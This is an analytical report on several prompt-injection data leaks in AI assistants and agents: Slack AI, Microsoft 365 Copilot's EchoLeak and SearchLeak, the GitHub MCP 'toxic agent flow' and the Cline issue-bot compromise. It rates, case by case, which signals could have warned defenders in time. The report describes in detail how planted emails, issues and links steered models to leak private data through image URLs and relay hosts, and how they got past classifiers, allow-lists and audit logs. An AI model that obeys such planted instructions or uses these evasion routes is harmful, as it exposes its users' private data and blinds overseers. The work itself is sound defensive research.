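PromptArmor reported the flaw to Slack on 14 August 2024. Slack asked for more information the next day, and PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. After another exchange on 16 August, Slack replied on 19 August that it considered the evidence insufficient. It said that the information requested in the first video had been posted to a public channel, and that it was "intended behavior" for any workspace member to be able to search public channels, whether or not they had joined them.

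Slack's reply was correct about permissions, since the user was allowed to read the attacker's post. But it didn't address the attacker receiving a key he was not allowed to read. Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem. PromptArmor was milder, crediting Slack's team with prompt responses and a real attempt to understand a new kind of attack.

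PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack patched the issue the same day. Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account in the workspace could, "under very limited and specific circumstances", phish other users for certain data. It said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* quotes a promise to notify affected customers if any came to light. Slack did not answer SC Media's question about instructions hidden in files.

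None of these statements explains what the patch changed, so it's unclear which signal, if any, Slack began to check. Slack's current guide to its AI protections lists URL filtering against phishing, which could catch a link to a new destination, but the guide doesn't specify which URLs are filtered.

Slack said it found no unauthorised access. That is plausible for a flaw that became public on the day of the patch, but hard to assess because Slack did not say which records it had searched. In those records, a successful theft might have looked like a user asking for her own key and then opening a link. Under Slack's current rules, Slack doesn't store search answers, and they disappear when the user closes them. If the same was true in 2024, an investigator could not have read the link's address afterwards.

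## What could have warned of the Microsoft 365 Copilot leak, which needed no click?

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. The attack worked if the employee asked Copilot a question about work that led it to retrieve the email, even if she never clicked a link or opened an attachment.

Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix that month, and the flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected but didn't explain how it knew. Any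 stolen data would have passed through one of Microsoft's own services, whose records it could have searched.

Ravia's report is the discoverers' own account. Reddy and Gujral wrote their case study later from published material and did not reproduce the attack, so their views on what would have stopped it are reasoned but untested.

### From the email to the image

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the attacker needed another way to get data out. Ravia's team used an image. When an answer includes an image stored on another site, the browser requests it automatically, and the image's address can contain data.

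The attacker's email looked like a guide for employees. When the user later asked Copilot about a topic the email seemed to cover, Copilot's search put the email into the same context as her internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in the context and writing it into the address of an image in its answer. The browser tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared. Its request went to a Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address for the browser, and the attacker could then read the data in his server's log.

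The moment of harm came when that second request reached the attacker's server, almost immediately after the answer appeared. The verdicts are as follows.

| Signal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Login anomaly | Silent | The attacker never logged in |
| Outside author | In time | The search retrieved an outsider's email before the model wrote its answer |
| Instruction-like text | Evaded | Microsoft's filter let the email through |
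| Private-data read | Silent | The attack could use whatever the user's own question had brought into the context |
| New destination | Evaded | Two controls checked destinations, and the attack passed both |
| Private data leaving | In time | The image's address contained the data before the browser loaded it |
| Task mismatch | In time | The user asked about work, and the answer included an image from a stranger's server |
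| Uncited source | Too late | The missing citation became visible only with the answer, when the browser was already loading the image |
| Abnormal pattern | Unknown | A demonstration has no earlier runs to compare |

Whether the attack included a private-data read is debatable. Goldman's article describes Copilot searching internal files because of instructions in the email, which would count as one. In Ravia's more technical account, those instructions only had the model choose from what was already in its context, such as the chat history and the documents it had retrieved for the user's question. The attack therefore didn't need Copilot to open any additional file.

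Ravia also says that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft (2025), in an article on its defences against indirect prompt injection, points out that administrators can use sensitivity labels to control which data Copilot uses. Both statements can be true, because labels could have kept some files out of the context, reducing what an attacker could take, but the chat history and unlabelled emails would still have been exposed.

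### How the email got past Copilot's controls

Microsoft had a classifier meant to keep injected instructions from reaching the model. Ravia's team got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the email's recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of realistic training examples, because an injection can use almost any topic, tone or language. Microsoft describes its classifiers as probabilistic, meaning they make attacks less likely to succeed but may not catch every one.

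This also limits what an investigator can learn from the injection flag in Copilot's audit log. The flag would presumably have shown no detection for the EchoLeak email, which means only that the filter found nothing.

The second control removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatting text in which a link's address usually comes right after the link's text but can also appear elsewhere in the answer. The control recognised only the usual form, for both links and images. Unlike the classifier, it didn't have to interpret anyone's intentions. The outside address was in the answer in plain text, and the control would have found it if it had recognised the other form too.

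The third control was a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser would let Copilot's page load images. This was an established remedy for this kind of leak. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft had used one in May 2023 to stop a similar image leak in Bing Chat. In EchoLeak, the policy at first stopped the browser from loading an image directly from the attacker's server. The researchers then searched the allowed sites for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They found a SharePoint service that did so only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then a Teams service that required nothing from the user.

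Ravia counts Copilot's source citations as a fourth control. The email asked its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the answer. The attacker caused this citation gap deliberately, whereas in the Slack case citations were sometimes missing without any effort by the attacker. Even when citations work, they are a weak control against this attack because they don't block anything. If Copilot had cited the email, the user would have seen the citation at about the same time as the browser requested the image.

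Besides removing the citation, the request not to mention the email may also have kept it out of the audit log. Pistachio found that asking Copilot not to link to a file kept the file out of the log. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported that gap to Microsoft a year earlier, so it probably existed throughout the months when EchoLeak worked. Pistachio tested files requested by a user, and it's unclear whether an instruction inside an email would have the same effect.

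Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the test after Microsoft's fix and found that the log listed the files. It also found that a separate compliance record in the author's mailbox contained the full text of Copilot's answer. An investigator with such a record could look for an image address in the answer even if the log entry was incomplete.

### What remained visible

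The earliest useful signal was that the EchoLeak email came from an address outside the company. The attacker had no account there, whereas the Slack attacker had an account in the same workspace, which made it debatable whether he counted as an outsider. Copilot's software could have checked the sender when the search returned the email, before the model wrote anything.

Microsoft describes a technique called Spotlighting that depends on the same information. The software marks outside text, for example with special characters between the words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Marking the text requires the software to identify which text came from outside, so it could also record the text's origin for a trigger. The documented audit log doesn't include a retrieved item's author, but it does include an email's identifier, which an investigator could use to look up the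 sender.

Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot should use only internal sources by default and add external ones when the user explicitly asks. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown outsiders never contribute to answers about internal projects. But in their table of defences, they mark the measure as failing against a leak that needs no click, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Their argument seems right for the attack as Aim demonstrated it, because the instructions would never have reached the model. The measure wouldn't help a user who had asked Copilot to summarise the email containing those instructions.

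The rule would also make Copilot less useful. Someone preparing for a client meeting probably wants the client's emails and the internal notes in one answer. So external text next to internal data is better as one condition of a trigger than as the only condition.

The email's structure was another possible clue. It was long, with headings on many staff matters, such as starting a job or taking leave, and it repeated the attack instructions under each. Ravia's team wrote it this way because many search systems split text into pieces, turn each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the pieces whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email about one topic would match only a narrow range of questions. In the demonstration of this technique, which Ravia calls "RAG spraying", Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

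A mail system could have detected that repetition when the email arrived, possibly days before the user asked her question. Repeating a passage under unrelated headings is odd in a letter from a stranger, but less odd in a newsletter that prints the same notice under every item. An attacker could also avoid the repetition by sending several emails on different topics, as Ravia mentions, or by changing random characters in each copy, which his team considered. In a test with one of OpenAI's text encoders, a passage changed this way was rated less similar to its original than two unrelated topics were to each other. The team expected a language model to still understand the altered text, but they didn't use this method against Copilot because they didn't know which encoder it used.

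Another possible warning sign is a single outside email that keeps turning up in answers about unrelated subjects. But this pattern would take more than one session to establish, and EchoLeak could leak data in the first.

The strongest evidence came last, in the image's address, which combined internal data with a server unrelated to the user's question. Searching the address for exact copies of internal data would have found the key in the Slack case, but it is less reliable here. The EchoLeak email contained a request for whatever was most sensitive, which might be a sentence about a merger or a person's salary, and the model could reword or encode it. An unusually long or random-looking address would still be suspicious.

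### Why the name of the site was not enough

A web address starts with the host, the name of the site that will receive the request. The rest can contain almost anything, including a second complete address. Copilot's list of allowed image sources contained only hosts. The image address in EchoLeak had a Teams host, so the browser allowed it, even though the rest of the address named the attacker's server and contained the stolen data.

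Once the request reached the Teams service, the browser's list no longer applied. The service fetched the second address from Microsoft's own servers, and a content security policy controls only what the browser does. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, where someone gets a trusted server to make a request of their choosing. A check that looks only at the host would pass the browser's request, because it goes to an allowed service.

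Microsoft had reason to know before EchoLeak that preview services could act as relays. Positive Security's *MS Teams* (2021) described four flaws in Teams' link preview feature, which the company had reported to Microsoft that March. By December, Microsoft had fixed only one. Security Affairs identified one of the four as a server-side request forgery, in a service whose internal path closely resembles the one in EchoLeak. Neither source establishes that the two attacks used the same weakness.

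Checking the whole address would have revealed the relay, because software could have found the second address inside the first and tested it as a destination too. A check against OpenAI's index of public addresses would probably have caught the EchoLeak address without any rules specific to Teams, because the address contained information from a private session and a crawler could not have recorded it beforehand.

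Checking each address on its own still misses data that an attacker spreads across many addresses. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, found in June 2025, that leaked private source code through GitHub's own image service. That service fetched outside images only if GitHub had signed their addresses, so an attacker couldn't just have the model add a secret to an address. SecurityWeek explains that the researcher instead prepared a valid signed address for each letter and symbol in advance. The order of the requests then spelled out the secret, even though each request was acceptable on its own.

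The same trick could work against OpenAI's index. Embrace The Red notes that anyone with a large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for one per letter and digit. The attacker would only need the model to visit them in the order that spells out the data. This is harder when requests arrive out of order or the browser doesn't request the same page twice. The article suggests preventing an agent from loading the same address more than once in a session. That would help against spelling, but an attacker with thousands of pages could assign a whole word to each. The warning signal would then be an abnormal pattern, such as a text answer that loads dozens of tiny images.

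A good check also has to cover every route through which data could leak. Embrace The Red says OpenAI's earlier protection was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps, and warns that developers may not apply the new one everywhere.

### Aim's "core red flag"

Ravia considers the email's request for information beyond its own contents the most important warning. He calls the attack an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent.

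He wants a separate name because "prompt injection" covers too many attacks to suggest a specific defence. He compares the problem to memory errors in ordinary software, where engineers could build a guard against a particular kind of overflow once they had identified it.

The red flag was in the email's wording, so it was present from the moment the email arrived. It would be hard to turn into a reliable filter, since honest emails make such requests too. The EchoLeak email differed in asking for the most sensitive item available, whereas an honest sender usually knows what they need. An attacker who expected a filter to catch that request could instead name a plausible category, such as salaries or passwords, and risk finding nothing.

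The movement of data is a more useful warning sign than the email's wording. Copilot put internal information into a web address that it wrote on an outsider's instructions, and a system could look for that however the email was phrased. Microsoft's FIDES takes this approach by controlling how information from different sources may flow through an agent. Microsoft's TaskTracker examines a model's internal states for signs of an injection instead of reading the text. Microsoft presents both as research and doesn't say that Copilot uses either.

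The warning sign from the fixed list of signals is the combination of an outside author and private data leaving. When an answer draws on both external text and internal data, Copilot could hold any image or outside link and let the rest through. This check would have applied to EchoLeak regardless of the email's wording. It should also interrupt few ordinary answers, since a reply about company policy rarely needs an image from an unknown server.

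It wouldn't fix the underlying cause, which is that instructions and data are mixed in one context. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's cofounder, told Goldman he expected a lasting solution to require either mandatory controls around the model or a new design that separates instructions and data more clearly.

### A hold has to come before the answer appears

Unlike the user in the Slack case, who had a moment to think before she clicked, the user in EchoLeak had no time to react. The browser requested the image as she started to read the answer, and according to Reddy and Gujral she would have seen at most what looked like a broken image or link. A warning next to the answer would have come after the leak.

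Microsoft relies on the user's consent for some actions. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. This works because people understand that sending an email gives information to someone else. Few people think of loading an image that way, and the browser loads images without a consent prompt.

Any useful hold therefore has to happen after the model writes the address and before the browser receives it. Copilot already removed outside links before the user could click them, so a better check at that point might not have added much delay. The software could also show the text and leave a blank space for the image until its address had passed the check.

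Blocking all images is simpler. After CamoLeak, GitHub disabled image rendering in Copilot Chat. Users lose some convenience, but the software no longer has to check which addresses are safe. Microsoft's July 2025 article, published after EchoLeak, describes a similar aim. Microsoft says it deterministically blocks known ways of leaking data, so that they fail even if an injection succeeds, and looks for variants of each reported flaw. Less than a year later, researchers again got data out of Copilot through an image.

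### SearchLeak and the prepared link

*SearchLeak* (15 June 2026), by Varonis, the security company that discovered the flaw, describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The attacker sends the user a link to Microsoft's real search page with a query in the address. When the user clicks, Copilot treats the query as instructions and carries them out. In the demonstration, it searched the user's mailbox, took the subject line of an email and put it in the address of an image. A subject line alone can be enough to do damage, since some services put one-time login codes there.

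The browser's list again allowed only certain hosts, and this time Bing relayed the stolen title to the attacker. It could do so because its image search accepts a picture's address and has Microsoft's servers fetch the picture. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of real attacks.

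SearchLeak left even less time for a hold than EchoLeak, because Copilot displayed its answer piece by piece as the model wrote it. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned risky page code into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the image. The safeguard would have worked if it had run earlier. Varonis concludes that such checks have to run as each piece is displayed.

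Four of the nine verdicts stay the same, and five change. The login anomaly is still rated silent, because the user is in her own session. The new destination is still rated evaded, this time through Bing. Private data leaving is still rated in time, but only for a check that examines the answer while the model is writing it. The abnormal pattern is still rated unknown.

| Signal | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Reason for the change |
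|---|---|---|---|
| Outside author | In time | Silent or in time | The attacker's text arrives as the user's own query |
| Instruction-like text | Evaded | Unknown | Varonis doesn't report whether a filter checked the query |
| Private-data read | Silent | Silent or in time | Copilot searches the mailbox, but the query tells it to |
| Task mismatch | In time | Silent or in time | The actions match the query, which the user didn't write |
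| Uncited source | Too late | Silent | The instructions don't come from a retrieved text |

Three of these verdicts depend on whether the system counts the text in the link as the user's request. If it does, the log shows an employee asking Copilot to search her email and Copilot doing so, and the request matches the actions. If the system treats the text as coming from an unknown author until the user confirms it, all three signals appear before the image loads. An investigator couldn't tell from the common fields Microsoft documents for the audit log whether a user typed a prompt or a link supplied it.

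Copilot could sensibly show the prepared query and wait for the user to press a key before running it. Many people would press the key without reading, especially if the query was long, but someone who expected an ordinary search page would have a chance to notice a request to search her mailbox.

Varonis recommends that security teams look for search links containing page code or instructions to put data into image addresses. This could catch the attack before the click if the link arrived through company email, but not if it came through a private messaging app. Varonis also advises users to inspect links before clicking, but that seems unlikely to help here, because the link leads to a genuine Microsoft site and the suspicious part is in a long encoded query. Conventional link filters would accept the link for the same reason.

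Holding the answer before display wouldn't stop every leak of this type. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a later flaw, patched by Microsoft on 18 August 2026, in the consumer version of Copilot. The attack again started with a prepared link, but the data leaked when Copilot itself fetched a web page whose address contained that data. No image had to appear on the user's screen, and the attack continued even if the user closed the tab.

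Varonis says CoSnitch produced "zero anomalous signals". That is a fair description of what a network monitor would have seen, since Copilot fetches unfamiliar pages all day and this request looked like any other. The description is less accurate for Copilot's own software, which had just read a private email and was about to send part of it to an outside server. The attacker could encode the text to hide it from filters that search for passwords, but Copilot would still be requesting an address built from data in the user's mailbox. To stop that, the software would have to check the address before Copilot fetched the page.

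## What could have warned that the GitHub agent was about to publish private data?

In May 2025, Invariant Labs showed that a stranger could make a coding agent publish its user's private information on GitHub. The agent was Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop app and connected to GitHub through GitHub's own MCP server. It wrote the data onto a public page, whereas in the Slack and Microsoft cases the data leaked through a web address in an answer.

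GitHub stores each software project's files and their history in a repository. Anyone can read a public repository, and anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue there, usually to report a bug or ask for a change. A pull request is a proposal to change the files, which the owner can accept or reject.

### From the issue to the pull request

The user in the demonstration had several private repositories and a public one called pacman, which held a simple version of the game. The attacker opened an issue in pacman, where he or she praised the project and said it was a shame that its author wasn't better known. The attacker then asked for a chapter about the author, based on the descriptions of all the author's repositories, and for a list of those repositories, adding that the author didn't care about privacy.

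The user then asked the agent to deal with the project's issues. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) reconstructs the likely order of the calls that followed. The agent listed the issues in pacman and read the planted one. It then requested the user's repositories, opened private ones, and created a pull request in pacman. The pull request contained the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

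A pull request can expose private data even if the owner never accepts it. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the private information didn't reach the project's description file, but that everyone could see the pull request. The harm may start one call before the pull request, when the agent saves the proposed changes to a branch (a parallel copy of the files), because a branch in a public repository is public too. A hold would need to cover both calls.

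Invariant calls this kind of attack a toxic agent flow, in which planted text triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls even though every tool is trustworthy and works properly. Willison had worried that people would create the lethal trifecta by combining several MCP servers, but he found that GitHub's server supplied all three parts by itself.

| Signal | Verdict | First visible | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
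| Login anomaly | Silent | Never | The server used the access the user had given it |
| Outside author | In time | First private read | The stranger's issue was already in the context when private data arrived |
| Instruction-like text | Evaded | Reading the issue | Invariant reports that many detectors missed the attack, but doesn't name them |
| Private-data read | In time | First private read | The request named only the public repository |
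| New destination | Silent | Never | The pull request went to the user's own repository |
| Private data leaving | In time | The call that writes to pacman | The call contained the private facts before GitHub carried it out |
| Task mismatch | In time | First private read | The agent could deal with pacman's issues without opening private repositories |
| Uncited source | Silent | Never | A pull request has no list of sources to check |
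| Abnormal pattern | Unknown | Unknown | A staged account has no earlier runs to compare |

The agent probably read private data before it opened any file. If it listed the user's repositories, the results would have included the names of private ones, and one of those names was among the leaked data.

The pacman repository was a dangerous destination for private data because anyone could read it. Software can check this easily, since GitHub records which repositories are public. A check for new destinations would have found nothing, because the user had worked in pacman all along.

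### What the user asked for

According to Invariant Labs, the user told the agent, "Have a look at issues in my open source repo pacman and address them!" Programmers often address an issue by opening a pull request, so the agent's pull request was the sort of action the user had asked for, and only its contents were wrong. If the user had only asked the agent to look at the issues, any pull request would have been a task mismatch.

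The private reads are harder to judge, but they seem to have gone beyond what the user asked for. She named one repository and told the agent to address the issues, and the planted issue asked for material from the other repositories, so one could argue that she had let strangers define the task. But a maintainer can address an issue by declining it, and she could write a chapter about herself from her public profile. By the test in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, the reads were a mismatch, because the agent could have finished the task without them.

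An automatic checker may still accept a suspicious step as part of the agent's task. In *Detecting Autonomous Chaos*, Mehta (2025) repeated the attack with other repositories and ran AlignmentCheck on it, a tool that examines an agent's reasoning for signs that it has drifted from its task. The tool flagged the attempt to read the description files for human review, but its written explanation described reading them as consistent with the task of addressing the issue.

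Mehta, who works for Straiker, which sells a competing product, presents this result as a weakness. He complains that the alert didn't connect the read to the later publication or show what had leaked. But a system that paused at the alert would have kept the private data from going out, so there would have been no publication to connect. The alert's explanation is a bigger problem, since a reviewer who trusted it would have let the agent continue. Mehta shows only one result, so we can't tell how often the tool would raise the alarm.

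Straiker's detector looks for a read of private data followed by a pull request with matching content. The two steps together are stronger evidence than either alone. The detector can warn in time only if the software compares them before sending the pull request, and Mehta mainly describes its alerts as useful for repairing the damage.

### Did injection detectors miss the attack?

Invariant, which sells a rival kind of protection, says many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss this attack. It doesn't name the detectors, say how many it tried, or give their detection or false alarm rates.

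The claim is still plausible. Most GitHub issues ask for changes, so a filter that flagged every request would flag most issues. The planted issue contained an odd reassurance about privacy, which a filter might have learned to flag, but an attacker could leave it out. The only evidence for the "evaded" verdict is Invariant's own statement, so the verdict can't support a comparison between products.

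There is firmer evidence that the model's own training failed to prevent the leak. Invariant identifies the model as Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time, and shows what it published. Invariant describes the text that hijacked the model as relatively simple.

### Approval prompts and "Always Allow"

By default, Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call, so a user who kept that setting had several chances to stop the attack. Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching individual actions. It gives no figures and doesn't say which setting its own test used.

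Some approval prompts would have revealed much more than others. The user expected a request to list pacman's issues. A request to open a file in a private repository should have seemed odd, but she would have had to notice the repository's name among the details of the call. The clearest warning in the session was the call that wrote the new text to pacman, because it contained her own salary, but she would have seen this only if the app showed the full text and she read it.

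By then she might have approved several harmless calls in a row. DevClass describes the resulting confirmation fatigue and notes that a prompt protects the user only if she checks all the details. *MCP vulnerability catalog* (sammorrowdrums, 2026) lists a related attack, reported by Palo Alto Networks, in which a malicious server repeatedly asks for consent until the user gives up and allows everything. GitHub's server was not malicious, so here the fatigue would have come from ordinary work. How people respond to such prompts would have to be measured.

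"Always Allow" is also a very broad permission. If it applies to a tool rather than a repository, a user who allows the agent to read files in pacman also allows it to read her private files. A narrower version could allow every read in the repository she named but require her approval before the agent opens another repository or publishes anything. In this session, it would probably have prompted her at the first private file and again at the pull request.

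### One repository per session

Invariant's main proposal is a rule that compares each call with earlier calls in the same session and raises a violation if they target different repositories, so it doesn't depend on the user's attention. The rule allows the agent to read the planted issue in the pacman repository, but not to open a file in a private repository afterwards.

Docker built a version of the rule that records the first repository an agent uses and blocks calls to any other. In Docker's published test, this version allowed a read from a public repository and blocked a read from a private one. The test did not include a live agent that had read the planted issue and might try other routes.

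One such route is the list of repositories. Invariant's published rule compares the repository and owner named in each call. A call that lists all the user's repositories need not name one, so it might pass. The agent would then have the names of the private projects and could publish them in pacman without breaking the rule. The salary and the travel plans would be safe if they appeared only inside the private files.

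A public repository can also contain private data. GitHub's definitions for classifying each tool's results, published on the documentation site pkg.go.dev, treat draft releases, unpublished security advisories and security alerts as private even when the repository is public. A stranger's issue could ask for details of a flaw that the maintainers haven't fixed. If the user's access covered those details, the agent could read them and post them in the same repository.

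Invariant's rule also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Suppose a company publishes a small library and uses it in a private product. A customer reports a bug in the library, and the cause becomes clear only from how the product calls it. An agent following the rule couldn't look at the product's code. It also couldn't copy a settings file between two public repositories, where there is no private data to protect, or search all of a team's projects for an outdated component. When a job can be split by repository, the user can open a new session for each one, which also leaves the stranger's text behind. The library bug can't be split this way, because the agent needs to see both the library and the code that calls it.

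flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* argues that none of this requires a new product. GitHub has long let users create access tokens, the credentials that programs use in place of a password, for selected repositories only. With a token limited to pacman, the agent could have followed every instruction in the issue and still have had no private files to read. The failed attempts would even have been a useful warning.

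This is right for the user in the demonstration, and it was available at the time. It works less well for someone who also needs the agent in private repositories, because she would have to switch tokens between tasks or return to a broad one. Invariant raises much the same objection, saying that token permissions are often too rigid. Its rule sets the limit separately for each session, so the user doesn't have to decide in advance.

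### Secret scanning and the salary

In August 2025, three months after the demonstration, GitHub began scanning the input of every tool call that its hosted MCP server makes to a public repository. If the scanner finds a secret, the server blocks the call and gives the reason. The user can bypass the block if she meant to publish the text. GitHub presented the feature partly as a defence against prompt injection.

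This trigger is well designed. The scanner looks for a kind of private data in the outgoing call itself, before anyone outside can see it, and the server can hold the call without asking the user to judge the whole session. Detection also doesn't depend on who planted the instructions or how they were worded.

This feature would not have stopped the leak. GitHub uses "secrets" to mean things such as tokens, keys and credentials, and says the feature won't stop leaks of other data. The salary, relocation plan and project name in this case were just ordinary numbers and words.

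If the agent had copied an access key from one of the private files, the scanner might have blocked the entire call, including the salary. But the reply to a blocked call is meant for the agent to use, and GitHub tells users they can remove the secret and try again. An agent still following the planted issue's instructions could remove the key and publish the rest.

GitHub has since extended the scanning, but it still looks only for secrets. The protection now also covers private repositories whose owners pay for GitHub Advanced Security. In May 2026, GitHub made a separate tool generally available that lets an agent check code for secrets before saving it (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents* mentions an expansion to secrets that have no predefined format, which should catch more passwords but not a salary.

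Private data other than keys also leaks in large amounts. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that coding agents had posted internal images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. A scanner that looks for keys in text would not stop a picture of an invoice.

### Hiding what strangers write

In December 2025 GitHub (2025) next added lockdown mode, an optional setting that limits what the agent can read. It withholds text in public repositories if the author lacks push access, meaning permission to change the files directly, so outside authorship triggers the block. The attacker lacked push access. With the setting on, a call to read his issue would have returned an error and the agent would never have seen the instructions.

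The announcement lists the calls for reading a single issue and its comments, but not the call for listing a repository's issues, which came first in Docker's reconstruction. Elsewhere, GitHub describes the mode as covering issues in general. The mode also depends on correctly checking who has access. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes a flaw that made servers shared by several people run these checks for everyone with the first user's credentials.

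The larger difficulty is that strangers write many of the issues in an open-source project. DevClass called an earlier proposal for the same filter crude because it would remove many useful contributions. The user in the demonstration wanted the agent to address issues in her open-source project, but in lockdown mode the agent would have handled only issues from people who could already change the code.

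The same release removes hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests by default. This filter would not have removed the planted instructions, because they were visible in the issue, although Docker describes them as hidden.

GitHub's research group has a more flexible filter for Agentic Workflows, a GitHub product that starts an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* says the filter ranks each item by its author's role and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. A maintainer can let the agent see a stranger's issue by adding a label or, if she has set this up, a thumbs-up. The filter logs everything it removes, so she can see which useful reports the agent missed. However, she has to read the issue before endorsing it, and she might well endorse a friendly request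 for a chapter about the author.

GitHub Next says the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories. The system tracks where private data goes but doesn't yet block it. Noma Labs, part of a security company, demonstrated such a leak in Agentic Workflows in 2026. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an outsider with no login could obtain an organisation's private data by posting an issue in one of its public repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the issue was made to look like a request from a sales executive, and the agent posted the contents of a private file in a public comment. The researchers got past GitHub's guardrails against this by adding one word.

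The signals were almost the same as in Invariant's demonstration, except that a public comment replaced the pull request. The agent also ran with no user present, so nobody saw an approval prompt, and there was no user request to compare with the agent's actions, only the standing instructions in the workflow file. The bot that read issues for the coding tool Cline worked similarly.

### Holding the pull request instead

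A hold can also come later, when the agent tries to publish. In 2026 Microsoft and GitHub built an experimental version of this, which Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains using an attack modelled on Invariant's. GitHub's MCP server labels each result to show whether outsiders could have influenced the text and whether the text is private. The agent's software combines the labels of everything the agent has read. Once that includes both private text and text outsiders could have influenced, the software won't let the agent post publicly on its own.

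In the demonstration, the software would have labelled the context untrusted when the agent read the planted issue, and private when the first private result arrived. The agent could have kept reading, but the software would have blocked it from writing to pacman. Unlike secret scanning, this check doesn't depend on recognising a salary, and it still works if the agent rewords the data, because the label applies to the whole context.

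This check interrupts less legitimate work than the one-repository rule. An agent can copy settings between public repositories or search a team's private ones without interruption. The customer's bug report would still cause a hold, because the agent would have read a stranger's text and private code before proposing a public fix. The fix might be one harmless line, but the software can't tell that from the labels. A person would have to look, and Microsoft suggests that the approval prompt should show where the untrusted text came from and who would gain access to the data. Deciding whether those people should see the data is much easier than deciding whether to allow the next tool call.

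The labels are partly guesswork. GitHub's published definitions label files in a private repository as trusted because only collaborators can change them. If a collaborator pastes a customer's email into such a file, the outsider's words would be labeled trusted too. Issues are safer because their text is labeled untrusted even in private repositories.

Users have to switch the feature on in both the server and GitHub's command-line agent, and it doesn't yet cover all of the server's tools. The labels help only if the agent's software acts on them. An app that doesn't recognise them can still use the server, and its agent could still publish the salary.

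## Which signals appeared before and during the Cline release compromise?

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, was real, whereas the Slack, Copilot and GitHub MCP leaks were demonstrations. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version, which was available for about eight hours and downloaded about 4,000 times. The credential probably leaked after someone hijacked the bot that sorted incoming issues in Cline's GitHub repository.

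The unauthorised version installed the personal agent OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the version otherwise matched the previous release and that nobody accessed user data. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. The same flaw had also exposed the credentials for Cline's code editor extension. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker could have used them to send malicious code to an extension with more than five million installs.

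### From the new bot to the bad release

Cline added the bot on 21 December 2025. Whenever anyone opened an issue, GitHub started a temporary machine and ran Claude on it. Claude's prompt included the issue's title, and Claude had permission to run any command. The bot had no access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found a way around that limit, which he describes in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). The bot and a more powerful job shared a build cache, which stores software components so that each build doesn't have to download them again. Every night, the more powerful job built a test version of Cline, partly from the cache, and published it. Code running on the bot's machine could replace the cached components with altered ones, and the nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials. These included a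 token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages.

Michael Bargury, who had also found the gap in Copilot's audit log, later reconstructed the attack from public records of GitHub activity. His *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) gives the full sequence. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), published by the security company StepSecurity, gives the most precise times for the release itself.

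| Date (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting bot | Cline |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | Khan |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with instructions for the bot in its title | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly builds fail in an unusual way | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the bot but deletes the wrong npm token | Cline |
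| 10 February | Khan receives an anonymous email from someone who claims to have valid credentials | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens | Khan |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes the unauthorised version on npm | Likhith |
| 17 February, 11:40 | StepSecurity's monitoring flags it | Likhith |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, and seven minutes later marks the bad one as deprecated | OSV |

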